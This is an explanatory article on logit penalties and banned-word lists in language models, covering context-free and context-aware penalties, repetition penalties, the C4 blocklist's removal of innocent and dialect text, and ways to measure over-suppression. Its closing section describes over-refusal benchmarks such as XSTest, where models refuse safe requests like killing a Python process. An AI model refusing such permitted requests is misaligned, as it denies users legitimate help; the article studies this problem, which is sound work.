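# Context-aware and context-free penalties on unwanted tokens, and why banned-word lists suppress innocent uses

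## What is a token penalty, and when does it depend on context?

A token penalty lowers the chance that a language model will write a particular word, word fragment or symbol. Developers use penalties to reduce profanity, repetitive loops, clichés and harmful text. The simplest penalties are the same in every context, while others depend on the preceding text. The difference matters because most unwanted words are acceptable in some contexts. For example, "kill" can be part of a threat, but it is also the usual term for ending an unresponsive computer program.

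### From prefix to token

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. To choose the next token, a model computes a raw score, called the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It computes these scores from the prefix, which is all the text before the next token, including the user's request and whatever the model has already written in reply. The vocabulary can be large, and the model trained in *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) had one of roughly 250,000 tokens.

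The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

p(v | prefix) = exp(z(v | prefix)) / Σ exp(z(u | prefix))

Here z is the logit, v is the token in question, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to every logit leaves them unchanged. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

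A decoding rule then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. Keskar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about the capital of Australia. A well-trained model gives Canberra the most probability and leaves a little for Melbourne, Sydney, Perth and a few other cities, so greedy decoding answers correctly and sampling occasionally does not. The chosen token joins the prefix, and the model computes new logits for the next position.

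### A fixed number or a varying one

A penalty during generation steps in between the logits and the softmax. A context-free penalty subtracts a number b(v) from the logit of token v, and it subtracts the same number at every step:

new logit of v = z(v | prefix) − b(v)

A context-aware penalty subtracts a number that depends on the prefix as well:

new logit of v = z(v | prefix) − b(v, prefix)

With either kind of penalty, the token's final probability still depends on the prefix, because its logit does. A context-free penalty is the same size for every prefix.

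Commercial systems offer the context-free version as an ordinary setting. According to OpenAI's API reference, the logit_bias parameter takes a list of tokens, each with a number between −100 and 100, and adds those numbers to the logits before sampling. (The sign is the reverse of the one used here, so a bias of −4 is a penalty of 4.) OpenAI's help page says that values around −1 or 1 shift the odds modestly and that −100 blocks a token in most cases. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* documents an open-source library in which the code that changes the scores receives both the tokens so far and the current scores. That code can use the tokens so far to make the penalty depend on context, or ignore them and apply fixed numbers, which makes the penalty context-free.

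A hard ban sets b to infinity. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) imposed one by setting the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity at every step. The softmax then gives those tokens a probability of exactly zero and redistributes their probability among the remaining tokens. Any finite b is a soft ban, which makes the token less likely but still possible. With greedy decoding, though, a soft ban either changes which token is chosen at a given position or has no effect on the output there. If the top token carries a penalty of 4 and the others carry none, the output changes only when the second-highest logit is within 4 of the highest before the penalty.

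As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model gives "kill" a probability of 0.80 at the gap in "To stop the hung program, ... the process" and a probability of 0.30 in the middle of a threatening message.

| Penalty on "kill" (illustrative) | Computer instruction | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| b = 1 everywhere | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| b = 4 everywhere | 0.07 | 0.008 |
| Hard ban everywhere | 0 | 0 |
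| b = 0 in the instruction, b = 4 in the threat | 0.80 | 0.008 |

Subtracting 4 from a token's logit divides its odds by e⁴, or about 55. This lowers the odds of "kill" from 4 to about 0.07 in the instruction, and from roughly 0.43 to 0.008 in the threat.

The instruction contains a benign use, which is an occurrence of a listed word that does none of the harm it was listed for. Over-suppression is the loss of benign uses to a penalty meant for unwanted ones, as in the fall from 0.80 to 0.07. Under-suppression is unwanted content that remains after the penalty. With b = 1, for example, the threat still contains "kill" about one time in seven. A threat that uses "hurt" instead would also be under-suppression.

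A context-free penalty can reduce one of these failures only by making the other worse. Raising b divides the odds of "kill" by the same factor in both texts, so for any finite b the odds stay about nine times higher in the instruction than in the threat. A context-free penalty therefore cannot produce the last row of the table.

Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, worked out a condition under which one fixed set of numbers is enough. They start from a reward for finished answers and a requirement that the adjusted model stay close to the original. The ideal correction to the logit of v at a given prefix is then log Z(prefix, v). To find Z, imagine that the original model writes v at this point and finishes the answer on its own; Z is the average, over all the answers that could follow, of the exponential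 of the (scaled) reward. A fixed set of numbers δ(v) reproduces the ideal correction exactly if the correction splits into one part that depends only on the token and one that depends only on the prefix:

log Z(prefix, v) = δ(v) + c(prefix)

The second part has no effect, because it shifts every logit by the same amount. So the condition requires the reward to favour the same tokens over the others by the same margins at every point in every text. It fails for "kill" in the example, because the right correction relative to the other tokens is 0 in the instruction and −4 in the threat. Cohen and colleagues expect it to hold roughly for formatting and the cues that end an answer, among other things. They also bound the loss when it holds only roughly, though the bound loosens as answers get longer.

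### How the token came to be unwanted

Whether the penalty varies with the prefix does not depend on how the token was judged unwanted. That judgment may come from a list or from reading text in which the token occurs, and each source has been used with both fixed and context-dependent penalties. A method that learned from whole texts can therefore still apply the same penalty in every context.

| | Same penalty at every prefix | Penalty varies with the prefix |
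|---|---|---|
| **A list marks the token as unwanted** | A filter that zeroes every word on a profanity list | Training that pushes a listed name down at the points where the model wrote it |
| **Reading text marks the token as unwanted** | A fixed score per token, learned from text with toxicity labels | A second model that rates each candidate token in its context |

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of how readily language models produce toxic text, covers both context-free cases. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, its word filter gives zero probability to every word on a list of profanity, slurs and swearwords, regardless of context.

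The same study also tried vocabulary shifting. This method learns from text labeled for toxicity how strongly each token in GPT-2's vocabulary is associated with toxic or non-toxic writing, then adds a fixed boost to the logits of the non-toxic tokens. But after training, each token has the same score in every sentence, so *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) finds that vocabulary shifting has much the same problem as a blocklist.

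In a more recent example, Cohen and colleagues tried to make models more concise by learning one fixed number per token from the lengths of complete answers to mathematics problems. The learned numbers make tokens that end an answer more likely and tokens of explanation and continuation less likely. On the MATH benchmark, they shortened the average answer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, from 941 tokens to 864. Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights and so can respond to the prefix, brought the average down to 466. Context may not account for the whole difference, because fine-tuning also adjusted about ten million numbers and used a different reward. But Cohen and colleagues say the main risk of the fixed numbers is that, because they ignore context, they can suppress a necessary derivation or a useful check along with the padding.

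The top-right cell of the table covers methods that use a list to decide which tokens are unwanted but apply the penalty at particular positions. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) try to remove stock phrases from machine-written fiction. They identified these phrases by frequency. The name "Elara", for example, appeared 85,513 times as often in stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B as in human text. These counts don't measure whether a name suits a given story, but the training method works on one position at a time. After an opening such as "Once upon a time, Princess", it makes "Elara" less likely and favours other names that fit there, such as Nadia and Freya.

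Reward-Augmented Decoding is an example of the remaining combination. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes it as a method that takes the most probable candidates for the next token at each step and reweights their probabilities using ratings from a second model. That model, fine-tuned to prefer non-toxic text, rates each candidate by how likely it is to lead to non-toxic writing. "Kill" could get a good rating after "To stop the hung program" and a bad one in a threat, if the second model can distinguish the two contexts.

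### Where a penalty can act

Subtracting b from the logits of unwanted tokens during generation is the most direct intervention, and the only one where the developer sets b directly. Other interventions also lower the probability of unwanted tokens, but developers have to measure the size of the effect afterwards.

A token penalty can be added to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) adds a term that raises the loss whenever the model gives probability to an unwanted token. Training builds the effect of the penalty into the model's weights, so no extra step is needed during generation.

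Developers can also filter the training data. *IF-GUIDE* compares a context-free filter, which removes every training example that contains a word from a reference list, with a context-aware one, which removes examples that a toxicity classifier scores above 0.25.

The last place is the instruction. A request to avoid a word becomes part of the prefix, so it alters the logits through the model's own computation, and it can include a condition, such as "unless the question is about computers". It doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid the word. Candussio and colleagues measured this with Taboo, a party game in which a player describes a word without using any of five forbidden ones. They ran 194 Italian cards through Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. When the prompt didn't mention the forbidden words, 34.0% of the model's descriptions followed the rules. An instruction that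 listed the words raised the figure to 91.2%, and a hard ban on the logits raised it to 98.5%. Nearly all the remaining failures under hard bans were descriptions that contained the answer itself, which the bans didn't cover.

How well an instruction works also depends on the model and its settings. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied in 97.4% of cases when it reasoned before answering and in 72.2% when it did not. Candussio and colleagues also tried steering Gemma's internal activations away from the forbidden concepts, but compliance reached only 55.7%. Paech and colleagues add that naming the words to avoid can backfire by making them more prominent.

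### The repetition penalty

The repetition penalty is a widely used token penalty that doesn't require choosing any words to ban. It lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. *CTRL* introduced a version in 2019 to fix greedy decoding, which correctly names the capital of Australia but tends to repeat itself. Keskar and colleagues divided the score of every previously generated token by a factor θ of about 1.2. Later software divides positive logits by θ and multiplies negative ones by it, because dividing a negative logit would make the token more likely.

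OpenAI's interface uses subtraction instead. In the formula that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives, the penalty on token v is

b(v, prefix) = α × (number of times v has appeared) + β (if v has appeared at all)

where α is the frequency penalty and β the presence penalty. By the definition above this is a context-aware penalty, since its size changes with the prefix. But it draws very little from the prefix: which tokens have occurred and how often. Their order and meaning have no effect. A threat that uses "kill" once incurs no penalty on the word. A manual on ending processes, which needs the word in every paragraph, incurs a larger one each time.

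A repetition penalty can corrupt text that must follow a strict format. JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, requires the same braces, commas and quotation marks repeatedly. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, asked a 7-billion-parameter coding model to write JSON to 200 real specifications. Without a penalty, 97% of the output was valid. The share fell slightly to 95.5% with θ = 1.1, but to 23% with the stronger θ = 1.3, because the penalty made punctuation required by the grammar less likely.

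Part of the damage occurs because the multiplying version's strength depends on how far each logit is from zero. That zero point is arbitrary, since adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. When Hollows applied the same θ to normalised log-probabilities, validity returned to 97%, but this version suppressed repetition less.

Hollows classes the subtracting versions as free of the problem, which is plausible for small constants, but the formula does not guarantee it. A frequency penalty grows with every quotation mark, and once it exceeds the gap between the quotation mark's score and that of an unpenalised runner-up, a greedy decoder will choose the runner-up.

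According to *LZ Penalty* (2025), better training has largely removed the need for such penalties in recent frontier chat models, even under greedy decoding. The setting is still widely available, however. Hollows found the multiplying version in fifteen software packages for running models, and one of them, Ollama, turns it on by default at 1.1.

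## Why does a banned-word list remove innocent text?

A banned-word list removes innocent text in two ways. The list is made of words but models generate tokens, so the ban can block strings that nobody meant to include. It can also block a listed word where the word does no harm. Better string matching prevents most of the first kind of error, but it still blocks a listed word in a computer manual as well as in a threat.

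### One word, several tokens

A token vocabulary has entries for frequent strings of characters, which do not always match whole words. Latitude's *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* explains how the company, which makes the text-adventure game AI Dungeon, dealt with this in GPT-3, an OpenAI model with around 50,000 tokens. "Paris" has one token, and "Paris" with a space before it has another. The lower-case "paris" is too rare to have its own, so GPT-3 assembles it from "par" and "is".

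A ban on one of these tokens leaves the others available. Latitude asked GPT-3 for the capital of France, using greedy decoding, and then penalised the token for "Paris". With no penalty, that token had a probability of 41%. A penalty of 1 lowered it to about 20%, just ahead of "par" at 18%, so the answer stayed the same. A penalty of 10 produced "paris" in lower case. The city disappeared only when Latitude penalised "par" as well, and GPT-3 then lost the correct answer and said that France is a country.

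AI Dungeon applied the same technique to words that players chose. Some players banned "suddenly" because they associated it with their character's death. Latitude searched the vocabulary for the word with and without a leading space, ignoring capitals, and found three single tokens: "suddenly" with a space, and "Suddenly" with and without one. It gave each a penalty of 100. If a word had no token of its own, Latitude penalised its first token, and acknowledged that this could block acceptable but rare words.

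About six months into GPT-3's beta period, Latitude described this as a trade-off it was still trying to improve. OpenAI's API still offers the logit_bias setting that AI Dungeon used, so developers who use it face the same problem with words that span several tokens.

### Banning the start of a word

Paech and colleagues give the example of a tokeniser that splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic". Banning the first token to block "catatonic" also removes every other word that starts with that token, including "cat" itself.

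Which words disappear depends on how the tokeniser splits them. If "category" has its own token, banning the token "cat" doesn't remove it. Readers can't tell from the list alone which words will be lost, and the answer can change when the developer switches to a model with a different vocabulary. Uncommon words are at the greatest risk, because tokenisers tend to give common words their own tokens and build the rest from pieces.

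A ban can also remove far more innocent text than unwanted text. Suppose, to invent a figure, that "catatonic" accounts for one in every thousand uses of the token "cat". A hard ban on that token then removes 999 other uses for each "catatonic" it prevents.

The usual remedy is to match the whole sequence of tokens, as the bad-words processor in Hugging Face's library does. It stores each banned word as a sequence of tokens. When the most recent tokens match all but the last token of a banned sequence, the processor sets the logit of that last token to minus infinity. If "catatonic" is banned and is split into "cat" and "atonic", "cat" stays available and "atonic" is blocked only directly after "cat". The penalty now depends on the last few tokens of the prefix, but not on what they mean.

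Sequence matching still makes some errors. Banning a single-token word blocks that token everywhere, including at the start of longer words. If a tokeniser splits "sextant" into "sex" and "tant", a ban on "sex" also blocks "sextant". Variants with capitals or leading spaces need their own entries. The model may also be able to spell a banned word with tokens that don't match the stored sequence, such as "cat", "at" and "onic" for "catatonic". Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024) address this in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* by converting the text back to its standard tokens before checking it against the list.

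The ban may also take effect too late. By the time the processor blocks "atonic", the model has already written "cat" and must continue from there, even if no sensible word fits. Ahmed and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of blocking one token at a time, because each choice looks reasonable locally but the model cannot revise an earlier one. Paech and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the model finish the banned string. Their software then returns to where the string began, lowers the probability of its first token at that position only, and lets the model choose again.

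When software tracks whole words, the effect on fluency can be very small. Ahmed and colleagues tested a simple version on Llama 3 8B with a list of profanity, slurs and swearwords. Perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to another model, rose only from 14.45 to 14.50. The share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 14.3% to 12.5%. But perplexity is a poor guide to over-suppression, because a sentence that avoids a necessary word can be fluent and still omit what the reader needed.

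### The Taboo experiment

Candussio and colleagues compared a crude ban with a more careful one on their 194 Italian Taboo cards, limiting each description to 30 words. The rules also forbid words that share a root with a forbidden word, so a ban has to cover inflected and derived forms.

The researchers computed the crude version, a static mask, before the model began to write. They reduced each forbidden word to its stems and dictionary forms, then banned every token that began with one of these or formed the beginning of one, for the entire description. One card asked for a description of "accipicchia", an exclamation of surprise, and its forbidden list included the phrase "per la miseria", roughly "what a misery". The software treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as separate forbidden words, so it masked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and articles and unrelated words such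 as "larghezza" ("width").

That card was an extreme case. The average mask covered 469 of the 262,145 tokens in the vocabulary, or about 0.2%. Even the mask for "accipicchia" covered less than 1%. But these percentages count every token equally, and "per" and "la" are among the hardest words to avoid in Italian.

The more careful version let the model write freely until it completed a word, then compared that word's stem with the forbidden ones. If it matched one, the software went back to the word's first token, blocked that token at that position only, and let the model continue, so "Per" and "la" remained available elsewhere.

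The table gives the results for Gemma 3 4B and for gpt-oss-20b, with and without reasoning before the answer. A description complied if it contained no forbidden word, related form or mention of the answer. Guessability is the share of cases in which the first token of the correct word was among Gemma's ten most probable predictions, given the description.

| Model that wrote the description | Compliance: static mask | Compliance: word check | Guessability: static mask | Guessability: word check |
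|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.5% | 96.4% | 17.5% | 17.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 82.5% | 82.0% | 24.2% | 24.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | 92.3% | 87.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |

The static mask had slightly higher compliance with all three models. Most of the gap comes from descriptions that contained the answer, which neither ban covered. With Gemma, 1.5% of descriptions contained the answer under the mask and 3.6% under the word check, a 2.1-point difference that equals the gap in compliance. The word check let through forbidden words only with gpt-oss-20b, in at most about 1.5% of descriptions.

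Surprisingly, although the static mask blocked hundreds of innocent tokens, it did not make the descriptions noticeably harder to guess. The two methods differ by at most one percentage point in the table, or about two cards. With gpt-oss-20b as the guesser, the scores were much lower, but the gap was again no more than about one point. Candussio and colleagues conclude that guessability stayed broadly stable across their methods. This weakens the case against the static mask, at least for short descriptions.

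Hard bans even compared well with a simple instruction to avoid the words. The guessability of Gemma's descriptions was 17.5% with the mask and 11.3% with the instruction, and equally few descriptions gave the answer away. Human guessers found the correct word 38.1% of the time under constrained generation and 23.4% under the instruction. The comparison is less reliable for gpt-oss-20b without reasoning, because 17.5% of its descriptions contained the answer under either ban, compared with 3.1% under the instruction, and the answer is presumably easier to guess when the description contains it.

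Of the constrained descriptions that the human guessers read, 6.35% switched into another language, while none of those written with the instruction did. One constrained description of semolina was about a small, salty drop of liquid. Guessing scores were low under every method, so a moderate loss of quality might not have shown up in them.

Taboo is also an unusually easy test for a ban, because many descriptions of a carpenter are acceptable and a model that loses one word can use another. A medical leaflet or a quotation may need a particular word that has no substitute. Masks also work less well with longer texts and longer lists. Paech and colleagues found that banning thousands of tokens badly damaged machine-written fiction.

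### When the word is right and the sense is innocent

A perfect string matcher would still remove "kill" from an instruction for stopping a computer program. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how often the word is harmful, and on how serious it is to remove a harmless use or allow a harmful one.

Suppose a model would use a word N times without a ban, and let h be the share of those uses that are harmful. Let H be the cost of leaving one harmful use in the text and B the cost of removing one benign use. Doing nothing leaves all the harmful uses in place, while a hard ban removes all the benign ones:

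cost of no ban = N × h × H

cost of a ban = N × (1 − h) × B

The ban is cheaper when h × H is greater than (1 − h) × B, or equivalently when

h / (1 − h) > B / H

The left-hand side is the odds that a use is harmful. If the two mistakes are equally bad, a ban is worthwhile only when more than half of the uses are harmful. If allowing a harmful use is 20 times as bad as removing a benign one, the threshold falls to one in 21, just under 5%.

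A judge of context offers a third option. This could be a classifier or a second model that reads the surrounding text and blocks only the uses it considers harmful. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful uses that it blocks, and its specificity is the share of benign uses that it leaves alone. It makes both kinds of mistake:

cost of a judge = N × [h × (1 − sensitivity) × H + (1 − h) × (1 − specificity) × B]

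If 100 of a word's 1,000 uses are harmful and all mistakes count equally, having no ban makes 100 mistakes by leaving the harmful uses in place. A ban makes 900 by removing the benign uses. A judge that catches 90% of harmful uses and allows 95% of benign ones makes 55, because it misses 10 harmful uses and blocks 45 benign ones.

The judge's advantage depends on high specificity. If specificity drops to 85%, the judge blocks 135 benign uses and still misses 10 harmful ones. That is 145 errors, compared with 100 if there were no ban. Benign uses outnumber harmful ones nine to one, so even a small error rate on them produces many errors. With 90% sensitivity, the judge needs a specificity above 90% to do better than no ban.

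The order changes when harmful uses do more damage. The next table keeps the same 1,000 uses and two judges, and expresses all damage as an equivalent number of lost benign uses.

| Cost of a harmful use, relative to a lost benign one | No ban | Ban | Judge, 95% specificity | Judge, 85% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 55 | 145 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 900 | 245 | 335 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 900 | 1,045 | 1,135 |

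At a ratio of 20, the ban is better than doing nothing but far worse than either judge. At 100, the ban is the best option, because the ten harmful uses that the judge misses outweigh all the benign uses that the ban removes. The ban overtakes the better judge at a ratio of 85.5.

These figures favor the ban because they assume that a blocked threat disappears. The model may instead write it again with "hurt" in place of "kill". Suppose 30% of the harmful uses return in other words. At a ratio of 20, the ban's weighted error rises from 900 to 1,500. If more than 55% return, the ban does worse than doing nothing. Substitution also raises the judge's weighted error, since the judge also acts on only one word.

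Banning a word may do little harm to a benign use if another word can replace it. A computer manual, for example, can say "end the process" instead of "kill the process". The Taboo descriptions remained about as easy to guess for a similar reason. Losing a benign use does the most harm where the exact word matters, as in a quotation, a legal definition or a command that the reader has to type.

How often a token is used harmfully depends on the setting, and so do the consequences of banning or allowing it. A player who bans "suddenly" from a private story has decided that losing its innocent uses matters little. Latitude kept separate lists for AI Dungeon's safe-mode settings, with some tokens banned in every mode. These lists account for the setting only coarsely, because within any one mode the penalty is still the same in every sentence.

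The calculation applies to each word separately. A list can contain both a slur that is nearly always harmful and a word such as "sex" that often is not, and banning the slur may be worthwhile even if banning "sex" is not. The list as a whole can therefore have a net benefit even when banning some of its words does more harm than good.

### What the C4 list removed

The best-documented case of over-suppression is C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), a large collection of English web pages that Google researchers built from an April 2019 crawl and used to train the language model T5. One of their filters removed every page that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". The list began as a way to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

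Once the list was used to filter C4, a false match did much more harm than in a search box, where it only hides a suggestion. C4 excluded any page that contained a listed word, so a long medical article could disappear because it mentioned sex once.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 without the word list and compared the two versions. The list had cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, or about 8%, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, or about 21%. The removed documents were therefore much longer, averaging roughly 1,400 tokens against about 430 for those that remained. A rule that removes a document for a single match would be expected to have this effect, since a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

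Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine and health, or legal and political matters.

These topics do not show exactly how many pages were harmless, because a political page can be hateful and a page about sex can be educational. As a rough illustration, suppose all the sexual clusters were harmful and all the others benign. By the rule above, the list would then be worth using only if keeping a harmful page did more than about 2.2 times as much harm as losing a benign one. A developer who wants to keep pornography out of a model might accept that trade-off, but would lose more than two other pages for each sexual page removed.

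Dodge and colleagues also searched for 22 kinds of identity terms and measured how strongly each was associated with removal. Words for sexual orientations, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had a stronger association than racial and ethnic terms. In a sample of 50 removed documents that the researchers read themselves, most of those mentioning "lesbian" or "gay" were offensive or sexual, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither. Several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

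The largest differences were between dialects. Dodge and colleagues estimated each document's dialect with a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations. The list removed 42% of the documents that the model classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to build datasets from web pages.

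Later work supports the direction of the dialect finding but casts doubt on its size. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) again found that the list removed a disproportionate share of documents classed as African American, about 37% by their counts. The researchers then asked three native speakers of African American Language, their preferred term for the dialect, to read a sample of the classified texts. The readers found features of the dialect in only 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and in 23.0% of those at 0.9 or more. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and the names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

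Some of the removed "African American" documents were therefore probably not written in the dialect. Deas and colleagues avoided part of this problem in a separate test, using software that detects 17 grammatical constructions, such as leaving out "is" in "he running". All 17 became less frequent after filtering with the word list, so the list did reduce the amount of the dialect in C4, even if the 42% figure doesn't reliably measure by how much.

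Neither audit trained a model on each version of C4 and compared the results. Dodge and colleagues expect a model to perform worse on text by and about the groups whose text the filter removed. This is a reasonable inference, but their evidence concerns the data, not the trained model.

### What later collections do instead

Many later datasets filter pages by web address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score based on the words in the address, with more weight given to severe words. Such a filter can remove a pornographic site but keep a news article that mentions pornography. FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token collection, also uses an address blocklist to remove adult content, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that FineWeb adopted several of C4's other filters, such as those for placeholder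 text and curly brackets, but does not name the word list among them.

Words in a web address can also produce false matches. *FLUX* (2026) rejects a page if its address contains a single "hard" term, even inside a longer word. "Soft" terms provide weaker evidence, so they count only if two of them appear. If "sex" were on the hard list, a page about Essex could be removed because of its address. The effect on the whole collection would be small, however, since each word rule removed less than 0.1% of the crawl sample that *FLUX* examined.

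Other developers still checked the text itself against word lists, but filtered less aggressively. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) notes that the developers of ROOTS, the training corpus of the multilingual model BLOOM, removed texts with a high proportion of words associated with pornographic spam, so a single mention was not enough to remove a text. *WanJuan-CC* (2024) describes a list of 36,289 unsafe words from which its developers tried to leave out terms that would remove too much text, and they used classifiers to catch what the list missed. The developers of Dolma, another open collection, relied on classifiers trained to recognise hate speech and sexual content.

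*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) compared word lists and classifiers on sentences that mention identifiable people, taken from a 2024 web crawl. The C4 list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of the mentions, depending on the person's gender and origin, while three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1%. Nobody had labelled which sentences were harmful, so the lower rates do not prove that the classifiers were more accurate. However, the words that triggered the lists suggest many false matches. The most frequent matches for the C4 list included "dick", which is also a man's name. The most frequent matches for a second list, drawn from a database of hate speech, included "married to" and "of white".

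Replacing a list with a classifier still left differences between groups. The C4 list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. One classifier removed 0.89% and 0.21%, so both groups lost less, but the relative gap between them was wider. Not all of these removals were over-suppression. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the lists and classifiers removed.

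Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality, and found that 13 were more likely to remove text classed as African American than text classed as White mainstream English. They chose the texts using the same dialect classifier that their readers had found unreliable, so some of these filters may have been reacting to lists of names and search terms rather than to dialect. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that a filter without a word list treats dialects equally.

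Word lists are still used in some training pipelines. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German-first model for phones, reports using rules and word lists to remove profane content. For many of the larger models, outsiders cannot tell whether they use word lists. Stranisci and Hardmeier examined 55 technical reports and found that recent ones tend to contain little information about filtering, and that those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention a strategy for removing harmful text from the training data.

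## How is over-suppression measured?

To measure over-suppression, an evaluator needs two sets of test prompts for each penalised word: one where the word is unwanted and one where it is innocent. The evaluator runs the model on both sets, with and without the penalty, and counts how often the word appears. The result for each set is the drop in use:

drop in use = 1 − (use with the penalty / use without it)

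A large drop in the word's use is the intended effect on the unwanted set, but over-suppression on the innocent set. Pooling the two sets hides the difference, because a penalty that removes "kill" from every computer manual could get the same score as one that misses some threats. The rate without the penalty also matters, because if the model rarely used the word on the innocent set to begin with, the rate can't drop much there.

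Some existing tests count how often a word appears in the model's output, where a token penalty acts. Others put the word in the user's request and count over-refusals, which are refusals of safe requests, often triggered by words that look unsafe. A model under a penalty on "kill" might explain how to kill a Python process but write "end" throughout, in which case the first kind of test would detect suppression and the second would not.

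### Why the drop in use can mislead

In the earlier example, the model gave "kill" a probability of 0.80 in the instruction about a hung program and 0.30 in the threat. A penalty of 4 cuts its use by 91% in the instruction and 97% in the threat. The penalty subtracts the same number both times, but these drops alone make it seem to respond a little to context.

The drops differ because dividing the odds by the same factor lowers a high probability by a smaller proportion than a low one. The gap can be far wider than six points. If the model is copying a quotation and gives "kill" a probability of 0.999, a penalty of 4 lowers it only to 0.948, a drop of 5%. The contrast with the 97% drop in the threat makes a context-free penalty look highly selective.

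Comparing the word with an unpenalised token removes this effect. Let v be the penalised token and u a token with no penalty. The softmax divides both by the same sum, so the logarithm of p(v)/p(u) is simply the difference between their logits, and the penalty lowers it by exactly b:

shift = log-ratio without the penalty − log-ratio with it = b(v, prefix)

The next table uses "end" as the reference token in the instruction and "hurt" in the threat, with invented starting probabilities of 0.10 and 0.14.

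| Penalty of 4 on "kill" in both texts (illustrative) | Computer instruction | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "kill", before and after | 0.80 → 0.068 | 0.30 → 0.008 |
| Drop in use | 91% | 97% |
| Log-ratio to the reference token, before and after | 2.08 → −1.92 | 0.76 → −3.24 |
| Shift in the log-ratio | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Subtracting the shift on the innocent set from the shift on the unwanted set shows how much the penalty depends on context. The difference is 0 for a context-free penalty, and 4 for a penalty that is 4 in the threat and 0 in the instruction. This calculation follows from the definitions of the two kinds of penalty and is not a published metric.

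This measure requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services provide only in part or not at all. Training can affect any token, so averaging over several reference tokens is safer than relying on one. A hard ban makes the shift infinite in both contexts, so the difference between the two shifts is undefined.

The drop in use, not the shift, measures what a reader loses. A shift of 4 barely reduces use in the quotation but removes nearly every use in the instruction. The log-ratio indicates whether the penalty itself differed between the two contexts.

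### Asking for the word

The most direct published test of over-suppression is a requested-use test, which checks whether a model can still use a penalised word when the task calls for it. Paech and colleagues included one in their work on stock phrases. One prompt asks for a 500-word story that contains a given phrase from the banned list exactly three times, and the other is an ordinary creative-writing prompt that doesn't request the phrase. They consider the ideal method to be one that suppresses the phrase as much as possible in ordinary writing and preferably not at all when the prompt requests it.

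They call the requests "adversarial" prompts, which can confuse readers who know the term from safety research, where it usually means a prompt that tries to get a model to do something it should refuse. Here the user has a legitimate reason to want the phrase, and the model should supply it.

The test compared hard token bans, two training methods and the researchers' backtracking sampler, Antislop. A strength setting between 0 and 1 controls how far the sampler lowers the probability of a phrase's first token. At 0.4, the sampler suppressed the phrases 90% of the time in ordinary writing and fully allowed them when the prompt asked for them.

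That is a good result on both sets, but the penalty was the same size whether or not the user asked for the phrase. A strength of 0.4 divides the probability of the first token by 10,000, equivalent to subtracting about 9.2 from its logit. The phrase still appears on request because the request makes it so likely that, even after the reduction, it remains more likely than any alternative. This is the same effect as in the quotation, at a larger scale. The fixed size of the penalty matters when the word is appropriate but only moderately likely, because a reduction this large would remove it.

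The test does not cover benign uses that arise without an explicit request, as most do. Its prompt contains the exact phrase and specifies a count of three, so the request is clear and the model only has to copy the phrase. Someone who asks about the wall hangings of a medieval castle may never mention the word "tapestry", but a good answer probably needs it. A harder version of the test would describe the thing and leave the model to find the word.

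Paech and colleagues also say their method could unintentionally suppress legitimate dialects and minority styles. A test that puts the phrase in the prompt cannot detect this, because dialect speakers don't normally ask for their dialect's words by name.

### Safe requests that look unsafe

Research on over-refusal has produced much larger test sets. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary. The prompts fall into ten types of 25 each, including words with two meanings, figures of speech such as "kill time", and violent acts in video games. The test set also contains 200 clearly unsafe prompts, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible. One pair contrasts killing a Python process with killing a person.

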